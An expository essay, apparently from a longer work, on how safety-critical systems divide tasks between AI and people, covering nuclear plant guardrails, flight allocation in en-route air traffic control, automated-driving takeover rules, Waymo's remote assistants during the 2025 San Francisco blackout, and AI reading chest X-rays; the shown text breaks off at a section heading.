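Nobody can calculate how reliable an AI component is, so the regulators suggest relying on conventional systems around it, which could limit its inputs and outputs. For example, an AI might choose a pump's speed while a simple circuit blocked any speed outside a range that engineers had already shown to be safe. The engineers would not need to know why the AI chose a particular speed.

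This works only if everything inside the range is safe. Rapid switching between two permitted speeds might damage the pump, so the circuit might also have to limit how quickly the speed changes. The range has to remain safe even when other parts of the plant are out of service.

The regulators also see advantages in dividing an AI system into small modules, each with one well-defined function. Engineers can then trace a fault to a module and isolate it without disturbing the rest of the system. But a module tested in one place may not work in another. For example, a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building might not do so reliably in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions could differ from those in its training data.

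Like Bainbridge, the regulators are concerned about the monitoring that automation creates, and they warn against trusting the AI too little or too much. They want designers to decide how the operator or the AI will recognise that a person needs to step in, how the handover will work, and when the AI may take back control.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, says that AI needs a safe fallback state because people who are out of the loop cannot effectively make up for its limitations. Shutdown is the obvious fallback for a reactor, but cooling has to continue afterwards because the fuel still produces heat.

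### AI in control rooms since 2024

In 2024, a company that wanted an AI to advise its control-room operators had no specific standard to follow. The three regulators suggested that it identify the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, work out where they did not fit the AI, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

The NRC has since published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. In late 2026, the NRC called its AI work "super intelligence", a term it now uses even for ordinary language-processing tools. It is working with French and German partners on a method for using such tools in nuclear oversight. The American part classifies and analyses written reports of events at plants, but experts still make the judgements.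 Other NRC projects have explored machine learning for planning inspections and language processing for analysing regulatory documents.

These uses leave time for someone to check the result, and none of them controls a reactor. The NRC's description mentions no AI that acts in a control room without prior approval. But it covers the regulator's own research and preparations, so it does not show whether any plant or laboratory has gone further.

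## Air traffic control with simple flights given to the machine

Nuclear plant designers divide the work by how fast it must be done, giving automatic equipment the tasks people would be too slow to do. Air traffic control could divide the work by aircraft, with a computer handling the simple flights and a controller handling the rest. A controller often has several minutes to act, longer than a Patriot crew had, but may have to keep 20 or more aircraft apart.

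### The en-route controller's job

En-route controllers direct aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising height. Control centres divide their airspace into sectors. EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Two controllers work each sector there. The executive controller gives pilots instructions, called clearances, and has the final say. The coordinating controller deals with neighbouring sectors and keeps the executive's workload manageable.

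The executive controller has to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Each aircraft must also leave the sector at an agreed point and height, preferably by a direct route. These aims conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs early may occupy the height another needs, so the controller has to plan for several flights together.

Software already helps controllers spot problems. At Maastricht, an alarm warns them when two aircraft are about two minutes from coming too close. They can also use a tool called VERA to see how near any two aircraft will pass. The controller still decides what to do. The required distances between aircraft limit how much traffic an airspace can hold, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers' ability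 to monitor that traffic as the main constraint.

### Why advice on every flight can add work

A machine could propose a solution to every conflict between flights and let controllers accept or reject it. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at TU Delft, explains that this may not save time, because judging a proposal may take as much analysis as finding a solution, or more. De Rooij compares checking the proposals to the work of an experienced controller who sits beside a trainee and watches every move.

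Suppose a controller plans to turn one aircraft behind another, and the computer proposes a climb instead. The controller has to look for traffic at the new altitude, remember whether they were saving it for another aircraft, and compare the climb with the turn. Earlier research found that controllers more readily accept proposals that match their own way of working, but they need those proposals least.

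Europe's roadmap for air traffic management still includes this stage. By 2035, automation is expected to propose the best solution and the controller to approve it or choose another.

### Giving away whole flights

Allocation by flight assigns each aircraft to either the controller or the computer, which avoids the double work. The computer does everything for its own flights, from accepting them into the sector to passing them on, without the controller approving each step. The AI's region is therefore a set of flights, and the boundary is the rule for choosing them.

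De Rooij and colleagues at TU Delft first tried this with six Maastricht controllers, who each worked alone in a simulator for 90 minutes. There were 104 flights, with an average of 21 in the airspace at once. The computer followed simple rules. It could change the height of its flights to keep them apart and bring them to their exit level, but could not turn them or shorten their routes. If one of its flights conflicted with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve the conflict.

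The display suggested who should take each flight, using a different rule for each controller. One rule gave the computer all flights that changed height by no more than 2,000 feet. Controllers could ignore the suggestions and move flights between themselves and the computer.

Most controllers ignored the suggestions and gave the computer more flights than it had suggested. The six controllers handled flights themselves for only 23% of the total flight time, yet they issued 51% of the clearances. They often took a flight for less than a minute, gave it a direct route that the computer could not give, and then handed it over to the computer. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reported that most flights went to the automation once they had a direct path clear of conflicts. The controllers had thus made their own choice of which flights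 to automate, mostly those whose difficult part was over.

Workload ratings did not fall as the computer's share of the traffic rose, perhaps because the controllers were still issuing half the clearances. But in the questionnaire afterwards, they tended to think the automation had reduced their workload. Their workload was low in any case, since they had moderate traffic and no radio calls to make.

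The controllers thought their situation awareness had worsened somewhat, though all of them still rated it "okay". They all paid less attention to the computer's flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them, and treated them much like aircraft they had already passed to the next sector. This was a natural response, since much of the benefit of delegating a flight comes from not having to watch it, but it means their supervision of those flights was partly nominal.

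Only one conflict between a controller's flight and a computer's flight came close enough to set off the two-minute alarm. It surprised the controller, who had not noticed the computer's flight emerging from "a sea of blue aircraft" (the computer's flights were blue). The controllers dealt with the other potential conflicts of this kind in good time.

A single event cannot show how safe the arrangement is. The simulation had no wind, emergencies or delays in pilots' responses. De Rooij also deliberately left out automation failures, so the simulation did not test whether a controller would notice the computer making a mistake.

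De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, also asked the six controllers about giving the computer a whole sector, which would confine most interactions to the sector's edges. Three rejected this outright because they thought the decision should depend on the traffic situation. Two saw some use for it, for example when one sector was busy.

### When a simple flight meets another aircraft

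A simple flight, unlike a routine refund, can become difficult because of what others do. Even if it stays on course, another aircraft may turn or climb towards it to avoid a storm. Which flights are suitable for the AI therefore changes as the traffic moves, and a flight may stop being suitable several minutes after the computer has accepted it.

A sector with 30 aircraft has 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). If the computer takes 15 aircraft at random, 105 pairs belong entirely to the computer and 105 entirely to the controller. The other 225 are mixed, with one aircraft under the computer and one under the controller. If the controller has to solve every mixed conflict, handing over half of the flights removes only 24% of the pairs from the controller's responsibility. The aircraft in most pairs never come near each other, but a random split would divide the real conflicts in roughly the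 same proportions.

Mixed conflicts are also awkward to solve. The computer does not know what the controller intends to do, and the controller has paid less attention to the computer's flight. De Rooij discusses several ways to deal with them:

- The controller takes the computer's flight back and solves the conflict as usual. This was possible in the first experiment, but the computer gave no warning before the two-minute alarm.
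- The computer warns the controller earlier but keeps its flight, so the controller has to move the other aircraft. A later experiment used this method.
- An algorithm works out which aircraft can avoid the other with the smaller change of plan, and whoever controls that aircraft acts. Researchers have proposed this for dividing flights between two human controllers.
- The computer solves every mixed conflict. De Rooij warns that it and the controller might then keep reacting to each other's moves.

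Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute. If the alarm sounds two minutes before they would breach the 5-mile limit, they are 35 miles apart. With eight minutes' warning they are 125 miles apart, and the controller has time to look at the surrounding traffic before choosing a turn or climb. The warning can come that early only if the conflict is already predictable. If a pilot changes course suddenly, the controller may get much less time.

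### Deciding which flights are simple

A better solution is to avoid mixed conflicts by choosing the computer's flights carefully. *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "basic" flights from the rest for this purpose. Most earlier measures of complexity describe a whole sector, which helps a manager decide how many controllers to put on duty but not which flights to delegate.

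In an experiment in de Rooij's dissertation, 15 controllers looked at snapshots of real traffic with one extra flight added. They rated how complex that flight was and marked the other aircraft that made it complex. De Rooij then trained a model to predict which aircraft they would mark. The most useful feature was how close an aircraft would pass to the extra flight if both stayed on their current tracks. The second most useful was whether their altitude ranges overlapped, including the altitudes they still had to climb or descend to. Controllers marked only 17 of the 4,492 aircraft whose altitude ranges did not overlap with the extra flight's.

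The model picked out 79 of the 89 aircraft that every controller had marked, and eight that none had marked. A second model, built to predict the complexity ratings, explained only 16% of their variation. It seems to be much easier to predict which aircraft will interact than how difficult a controller will find the result.

Controllers did agree fairly reliably on the simplest and the most complex flights. De Rooij recommends leaving the doubtful flights in between to the controller, as at the refund desk. The experiment did not establish where to draw the line between the machine's flights and the controller's. The researchers asked controllers which flights they would be comfortable delegating, but a technical fault lost most of the answers.

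If the computer is given only the simplest flights, however, delegation saves little work. De Rooij cites research from the 1990s that proposed putting problem-free flights in a separate group. This gave controllers limited relief because they already paid those flights little attention. To save controllers much effort, the computer has to take some flights that need active control, and these are more likely to interact with other flights.

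### A test with fourteen controllers

The last experiment in the dissertation compared two boundaries. Fourteen controllers licensed for the airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once with each boundary. The traffic came from a Saturday in September 2023 and included 88 flights, with 25 to 35 under control at a time. With either boundary, the computer was meant to handle about half the flights.

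The first boundary used simple categories. Only 12 of the 88 flights, or 14%, needed no change of height. Including flights that changed height by less than 5,000 feet raised the computer's share to 36%, and adding arrivals and departures at Amsterdam raised it to 51%.

The second boundary divided flights by their predicted interactions. A fast simulation estimated each flight's path through the airspace and identified pairs that might pass within 10 nautical miles of each other, twice the legal minimum. It then assigned both aircraft in each pair to the controller or both to the computer, so that whichever was responsible could choose which aircraft to move.

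This cannot separate the traffic completely. If one aircraft interacts with two others, all three have to go to either the machine or the controller, and in a crowded sector such chains could include a large share of the flights. Predictions also go wrong when pilots or controllers change their plans.

The computer was more capable than in the first experiment. It could give direct routes as well as change heights, and it was meant to warn the controller of a mixed conflict eight minutes before the aircraft would come too close. The controller could not take over the computer's flights.

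Controllers preferred the boundary based on interactions, and it made the traffic slightly more efficient. It made no statistically significant difference to their workload for the first 20 minutes. Workload was significantly lower with this boundary in the last five minutes, but by then a group of aircraft climbing out of London had left controllers handling only 46% of the flights themselves, compared with 63% under the simple categories. The drop in workload also appeared only among controllers who had tried the simple categories first, so growing familiarity with the simulator may have contributed.

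The result therefore supports the idea that controllers like interacting flights to be kept together, but it is weak evidence that this reduces their workload. De Rooij also concluded that the computer needs to be able to give every kind of instruction a controller can, and to take account of the standing agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise it will handle flights in ways the controller does not expect, and cause mixed conflicts that better allocation could not prevent.

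Four pairs of controllers had worked this airspace on the day itself, while one person and a computer managed it in the simulator. These staffing levels aren't directly comparable, because the simulator had no radio calls, no coordination with other sectors and no wind, and the automation never failed.

### ARGOS at Maastricht

The Maastricht centre is developing a system called ARGOS along these lines. Its planners, Hendrickx and Tisza, set out three aims in 2019. ARGOS would fully automate planning before flights arrive, help controllers decide what to do in complex traffic, and take full control of basic traffic. The centre envisages three ways of running it, which de Rooij summarises:

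| Level | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves or rejects each plan, or asks for a new one |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm gives it | Controls the other flights and can take back any of ARGOS's |
| 3 | Controls every flight and raises an alert when one is outside its "comfort zone" | Watches that flight or takes it back, which returns the system to level 2 |

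Level 2 allocates work by flight. At level 1, the controller is in the loop for every flight and may face the double work described earlier. Maastricht still plans to introduce level 1 first, gradually, so that controllers can learn to trust ARGOS and engineers can check that it works. At level 3, the controller is on the loop for the whole sector and relies on ARGOS to detect when it needs help. Marot and colleagues' power-grid competition showed how hard it can be for an AI to raise an alarm at the right time.

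ARGOS was still in development when de Rooij described it in May 2025. The parts already in use gave controllers information and left the decisions to them. Since 2020, the menus for entering clearances have used colour to show which heights other traffic occupies. In 2024, the centre added LORD, a display that shows which combinations of height and heading are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. This avoids some of the double work, because controllers can check their own plan against the display without evaluating a second plan.

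In 2026, researchers were still studying how to choose the flights for level 2. Verkade (2026) worked on the problem in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, a TU Delft master's thesis completed that January. ARGOS planner Adam Tisza sat on the graduation committee.

### Project Bluebird in London's airspace

In Britain, Project Bluebird brings together the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Part of its research is about how much work each aircraft creates for a controller, which is close to de Rooij's question about complexity.

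Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, trained a model on recordings of a busy sector above London from the summer of 2019, covering 46,570 flights and 116,614 clearances. The model treats the traffic as a network that links any two aircraft whose possible heights overlap. From a snapshot of the traffic, it predicts how many clearances the controller will give in the next ten minutes. Its predictions were much better than those from a rule of thumb based on interviews with controllers.

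The number of clearances an aircraft receives is a poor measure of the work it creates for the controller, because the controller may have to turn three aircraft to make way for a fourth that flies straight on. Henderson and colleagues therefore remove one aircraft at a time from the snapshot and run the prediction again. If the model predicts five clearances with an aircraft present and two without it, that aircraft accounts for three, even if the controller never needs to speak to its pilot.

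A measure like this could help identify flights that are safe to delegate, since it would catch an overflight that looks simple but gets in the way of other aircraft. Henderson and colleagues propose it for training controllers and redesigning airspace, and say it is not intended for operational use. The model did not control any aircraft, and they judged its measure of task demand by looking at example situations, so it is unclear how well the measure matches the effort controllers feel.

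The number of simple flights also depends on the sector. In the London sector, most aircraft are climbing from or descending towards nearby airports, so a rule that gave the computer only level flights would leave it with few to handle.

### The controllers' objections and the legal position

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to the general direction of these plans. Its *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) criticises the expectation that controllers will move from controlling traffic to monitoring or managing it, which would require new skills. IFATCA thinks that removing people from the system is unfeasible, and that trying to do so may make them more important, because automation lacks their adaptability and creativity. It also expects machine learning to introduce new uncertainties that could reduce people's control.

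IFATCA does not oppose new technology, but it wants designers and controllers to develop tools together, with the performance of the whole system in mind. It sums up its position as "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology". It cites the psychologist Paul Fitts, who argued in 1951 that people should have active roles in future air traffic systems. As a federation of controllers' associations, IFATCA has an interest in preserving its members' role, and its argument rests on general principles and earlier research rather than trials of particular systems. But its concern about monitoring fits what the six controllers said about the flights they had delegated.

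Hendrickx and Tisza had already made the developers' case in 2019 that controllers should focus on "the real, challenging work" and leave routine work to the machine. De Rooij adds that allocation by flight keeps controllers active, since they still control part of the traffic in full. This partly answers IFATCA, provided the computer's flights need no monitoring, but controllers could still lose practice at simple cases.

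European practice still assumes that a person is in charge. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, human operators bear the ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic management. They say the EU's AI Act offers a structured way to assess AI's risks, but think that critical systems such as air traffic control need more specialised rules. De Rooij wrote in 2025 that legal constraints ruled out automated decisions because the executive controller was responsible for the result. The algorithms for solving conflicts are also hard to certify, since nobody has been able to prove that they are always safe.

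Since 2020, nearly all flights above 28,500 feet in European airspace have had to carry a data link, which a computer can use to send clearances as text. But the International Civil Aviation Organization advises against using the link for urgent instructions, because it is slower than the radio and pilots do not confirm at once. A computer that cannot speak over the radio therefore has to leave urgent cases to the controller.

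Under the European roadmap, the law and technology would change gradually. The target for 2045 is "confined automation", in which the computer makes every decision within a defined scope and requests human supervision when it has to go beyond that scope. Until the law changes, a controller who delegated a flight would still be accountable for it.

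## Automated driving on limited roads

In air traffic control, a computer may no longer be able to handle a flight after another aircraft turns. The limits set for automated driving can be more stable, because much of the difficulty of driving depends on the type of road. Motorways separate oncoming traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists, so a system that works only on motorways rarely has to deal with them.

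### The operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which it may operate. This is the AI's region, defined in more detail than in any of the earlier cases.

The type of road is easy to check because a car can look it up on a map, but weather and light change during a trip. A European Commission working draft on automated vehicles (2021) lists the minimum visibility a vehicle needs in fog, the heaviest rain and deepest water it can drive through, and limits for snow, wind, brightness and temperature. The draft was not law, but it gives an idea of how much a definition of "good weather" has to cover.

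The car also has to detect each limit. It can measure temperature with a thermometer, but it has to judge fog by how far its sensors can see. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, addresses this with two maximum speeds. The manufacturer declares one for ideal conditions. During the trip, the system sets the other to suit the weather and the state of its sensors, and it continuously checks how far away it can reliably recognise an object. The region therefore shrinks automatically when it rains.

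### Who has to notice the boundary

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who must notice when the car is leaving its region or has met something it can't handle.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does while the system is on | Watches the road constantly | May look away, but must be ready to take over | Has no driving duty |
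| Who must notice the boundary | The driver | The car, which then asks the driver to take over | The car |
| Who deals with it | The driver | The driver, or the car if the driver doesn't respond | The car, which brings itself to a safe stop if necessary |

The driver of a level 2 car is on the loop and has very little time to react. At 130 km/h, the car covers 36 metres every second, so a driver who takes two seconds to notice that it is drifting has travelled 72 metres. The car may give a warning, but the driver can't count on one. A separate United Nations regulation for such systems, No. 171, keeps the driver responsible because the system only assists.

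At level 3, the driver no longer has to supervise the car but must be ready to take over when asked. *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes automated lane keeping as the first step from driver assistance, where the driver is ultimately responsible, to fully automated driving, where the manufacturer is.

A driving system with a higher level of automation can work in fewer places than one with a lower level. For example, a level 3 system might work only in motorway traffic jams, while a level 2 system might also steer through a city. The level 2 system can work in more places because its manufacturer relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

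### UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The first version allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h in a single lane, which in practice meant traffic jams. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Both versions allow automated driving only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

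Inside this region, the car must manage every situation, including its own failures. If a collision is so close that gentle braking can't prevent it, the car brakes hard or swerves by itself. Under the regulation, the driver handles only events that allow more time. Some of these are known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Others are likely to happen at some point but can't be predicted, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry.

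When such an event approaches, the car issues a "transition demand", which asks the driver to take over. It also switches off any entertainment on its built-in displays, but it can't switch off a phone the driver is holding. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a stop, but in a severe failure the car can begin immediately.

For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. If the car travels at speed v, waits ten seconds and then brakes at a rate a, the distance it needs is:

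distance = 10v + v² ÷ 2a

The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres during the 10-second wait and 35 metres while braking, roughly 200 metres in total. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres and 163 metres, about 525 metres in total. The amendment slightly more than doubled the top speed, which made this distance about 2.6 times as long, and the car needs information about what lies that far ahead.

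The regulation's term for this stop is a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard even with its warning lights flashing. The 2023 version allows the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so it may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

Like the 30-minute rule for nuclear plants, the regulation doesn't depend on a quick human response. But the order is reversed, because the car prompts the driver first and acts alone if the driver doesn't respond.

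### How long drivers take to respond

Ten seconds looks generous compared with the average takeover time in experiments. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they heard or felt the request, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

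Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median response took about 4.5 seconds when people had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when they had a second task. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but a few would still have missed a ten-second deadline.

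In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. This makes the short average response time from the 129 studies less reassuring, because in many of the experiments people had to act quickly or crash.

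Nearly all of this research took place in simulators, with people who had come to take part in an experiment on automated driving. A commuter who hasn't been prompted to take over in three months might respond more slowly.

### Why control comes back before understanding

Researchers usually time a driver's takeover from the car until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. The driver may not know much about the traffic at that point.

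In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied how this knowledge builds up. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, after which accuracy levelled off. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

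A driver who takes the wheel after five seconds may therefore know there is a car behind in the next lane, but not that it is approaching fast. Changing lanes to avoid roadworks could then cause a crash. The viewers also had an easier task than a real driver, since they could give the clip their full attention and didn't have to steer.

Drivers also take time to regain steady steering. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues compared two ways of switching off the automation in a driving simulator. Drivers were steering more steadily after about ten seconds when it switched off at regular intervals, but took 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control when it switched off because they had been looking away from the road.

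A motorway driver can't have the quarter of an hour or more that Bainbridge's plant operators might take before a shift, but could often have more than the regulation's minimum of ten seconds. When the car's route shows an exit three kilometres ahead, the car could prompt the driver to start watching a minute and a half before the turn. It could give much less warning of roadworks that aren't on any map. If the driver may still be catching up, the car can help by slowing down or keeping its distance from other traffic before it hands over.

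### New UN rules for cars without drivers

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the draft, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

Regulation 157 specifies in advance which roads and speeds are acceptable for lane keeping. The new rules rely instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which the law firm Sidley wrote before the final vote, the draft set no single numerical performance standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation would require manufacturers to test the system in simulation,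 on a track and on real roads, show that it can do the whole driving task, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale.

A safety case can cover a city taxi and a motorway lorry, which would need very different lists of permitted roads. It also makes approval depend more on how good the manufacturer's argument is and how closely officials examine it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

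### What remote assistants do

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. When its software cannot determine with confidence what to do, the taxi can stop or continue cautiously while it sends a request for advice to someone at a remote centre. That person has as long to reply as the car can wait without causing trouble, which is usually much longer than ten seconds.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, describes its assistants' job in *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't watch particular cars. A car sends a question, an available assistant answers, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. Waymo gave more detail in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven developers of automated vehicles. According to the letter, questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how to get round an obstacle. An answer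 normally arrives within seconds, and the car settles the great majority of questions itself before an assistant replies.

The other companies set different limits on what assistants can do. At May Mobility, assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's usual approved behaviour, so they are in the loop for any such manoeuvre. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, allows its staff only to give advice (Aurora, 2026). If nobody answers, the lorry is supposed to pull over safely.

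The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, disputes this, citing a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Federal investigators found that a remote assistant had given the car wrong information.

A car can reject a remote assistant's suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way. But when it requests help because it can't interpret the scene, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, therefore argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

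Markey's office also criticised connection delays, which averaged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300 one way, depending on the company. The office cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A delay of a third of a second is tolerable when the car is already stationary, but the car may wait far longer for an assistant to become available.

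### How many cars each assistant serves

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The true ratio is probably lower because some cars are charging or parked, although it is raised somewhat because some of the 70 are specialists who handle collisions and talk to the police. Waymo treats its own ratio as confidential.

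The number of cars per assistant can also be estimated from distance driven. Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week. Spread evenly over the week, this is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each assistant on duty. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, each assistant would serve about 23 moving cars.

Even 23 cars per assistant is well above the five to ten drones per pilot that Xu and colleagues considered realistic. But the pilots had to keep track of every drone, while a Waymo assistant can stop thinking about a car after answering its request. Fan-out for remote assistance therefore depends mainly on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes to answer.

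Nobody outside the companies can calculate it, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars often send requests when they could proceed without help. That is a reasonable objection to using the number as a safety score, but the number would still be needed to judge whether 70 people are enough.

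### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. When the lights at a junction are dark, Waymo's cars treat it as one where everyone must stop and take turns. They could do this without help, but sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

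*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest account of the consequences. Waymo had told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, an average of almost two per car. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to collect it.

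An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm got stuck behind a stalled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another stalled car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. So the overload had spread from the assistants who helped the cars to the hotline staff.

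SFMTA is careful about how much of the disruption it attributes to the cars, because the city's records can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. The records also probably miss many incidents, since they come from staff who were dealing with an emergency. Waymo's detailed records remained confidential, and the agency wants the state to make companies disclose more. But the hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

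Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. It is sensible for a single car to stop and request help when it can't interpret a situation. But staffing based on ordinary days is adequate only if cars need help at different times, and a blackout causes hundreds to need it at once.

If each request took an assistant 20 seconds, seventy assistants could answer 210 requests a minute. That would be more than enough if a few dozen cars sent requests each minute. But if 800 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last would wait almost four minutes, even if every assistant worked only on San Francisco. Many of the cars would then reach another dark junction and send another request.

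Stopped cars can also make the queue harder to clear. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Telling one car to go doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for an answer. Someone has to decide which car should move first, which is hard for assistants who handle one request at a time.

### Asking fewer questions

Waymo stopped its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. Ending new trips did not remove cars that were already stuck. Stopping earlier would have kept more cars out of the area, so the limits on where and when the cars drive need to depend on conditions across the city and at the remote centre, as well as on the road in front of each car. Zoox's letter to Markey describes a rule of this kind, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available,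 call in more staff or transfer work to another centre.

Waymo responded mainly by changing when its cars request human confirmation. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". In effect, the company let the cars act without approval in more situations because people could no longer keep up with the requests.

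This may be the right decision. If assistants almost always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway, the checks caused delay without adding much safety. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle them, but Waymo has not published how many involved an assistant, or how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks were useful.

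At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors pressed Waymo about how it would handle the next emergency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. A state law gave operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The rules discussed at the hearing set no such time limit for answering the cars' own requests for help.

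## Medical images that AI reads alone

Waymo's assistants fell behind when hundreds of cars requested help at once, while many radiology departments are behind all the time. An X-ray rarely needs an answer within seconds, so a radiologist could usually check any single AI reading in time, but the number of images makes it difficult to check them all. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and write that about 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and many of them show nothing wrong.

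### Why checking every image saves little time

If an AI marks a possible lump on an X-ray, the radiologist can check that spot directly. If the AI finds nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to confirm that, which is the same work as reading it without the AI. By the break-even condition from the refund desk, an AI saves no time on images that take as long to check as to read.

Marks from detection tools can also slow radiologists down, according to Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, because radiologists have to track down every mark and decide whether it is real (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). If a radiologist needs a minute to read an image and five seconds to dismiss a false mark, an AI that makes two false marks per image would add about 17% to the reading time.

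Other tools move urgent images to the front of the queue. This helps the patients who need treatment soonest, but radiologists still have to read the same number of images. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* describes an alternative, which is to reliably identify normal images so that no radiologist has to read them.

### Confidence as the boundary

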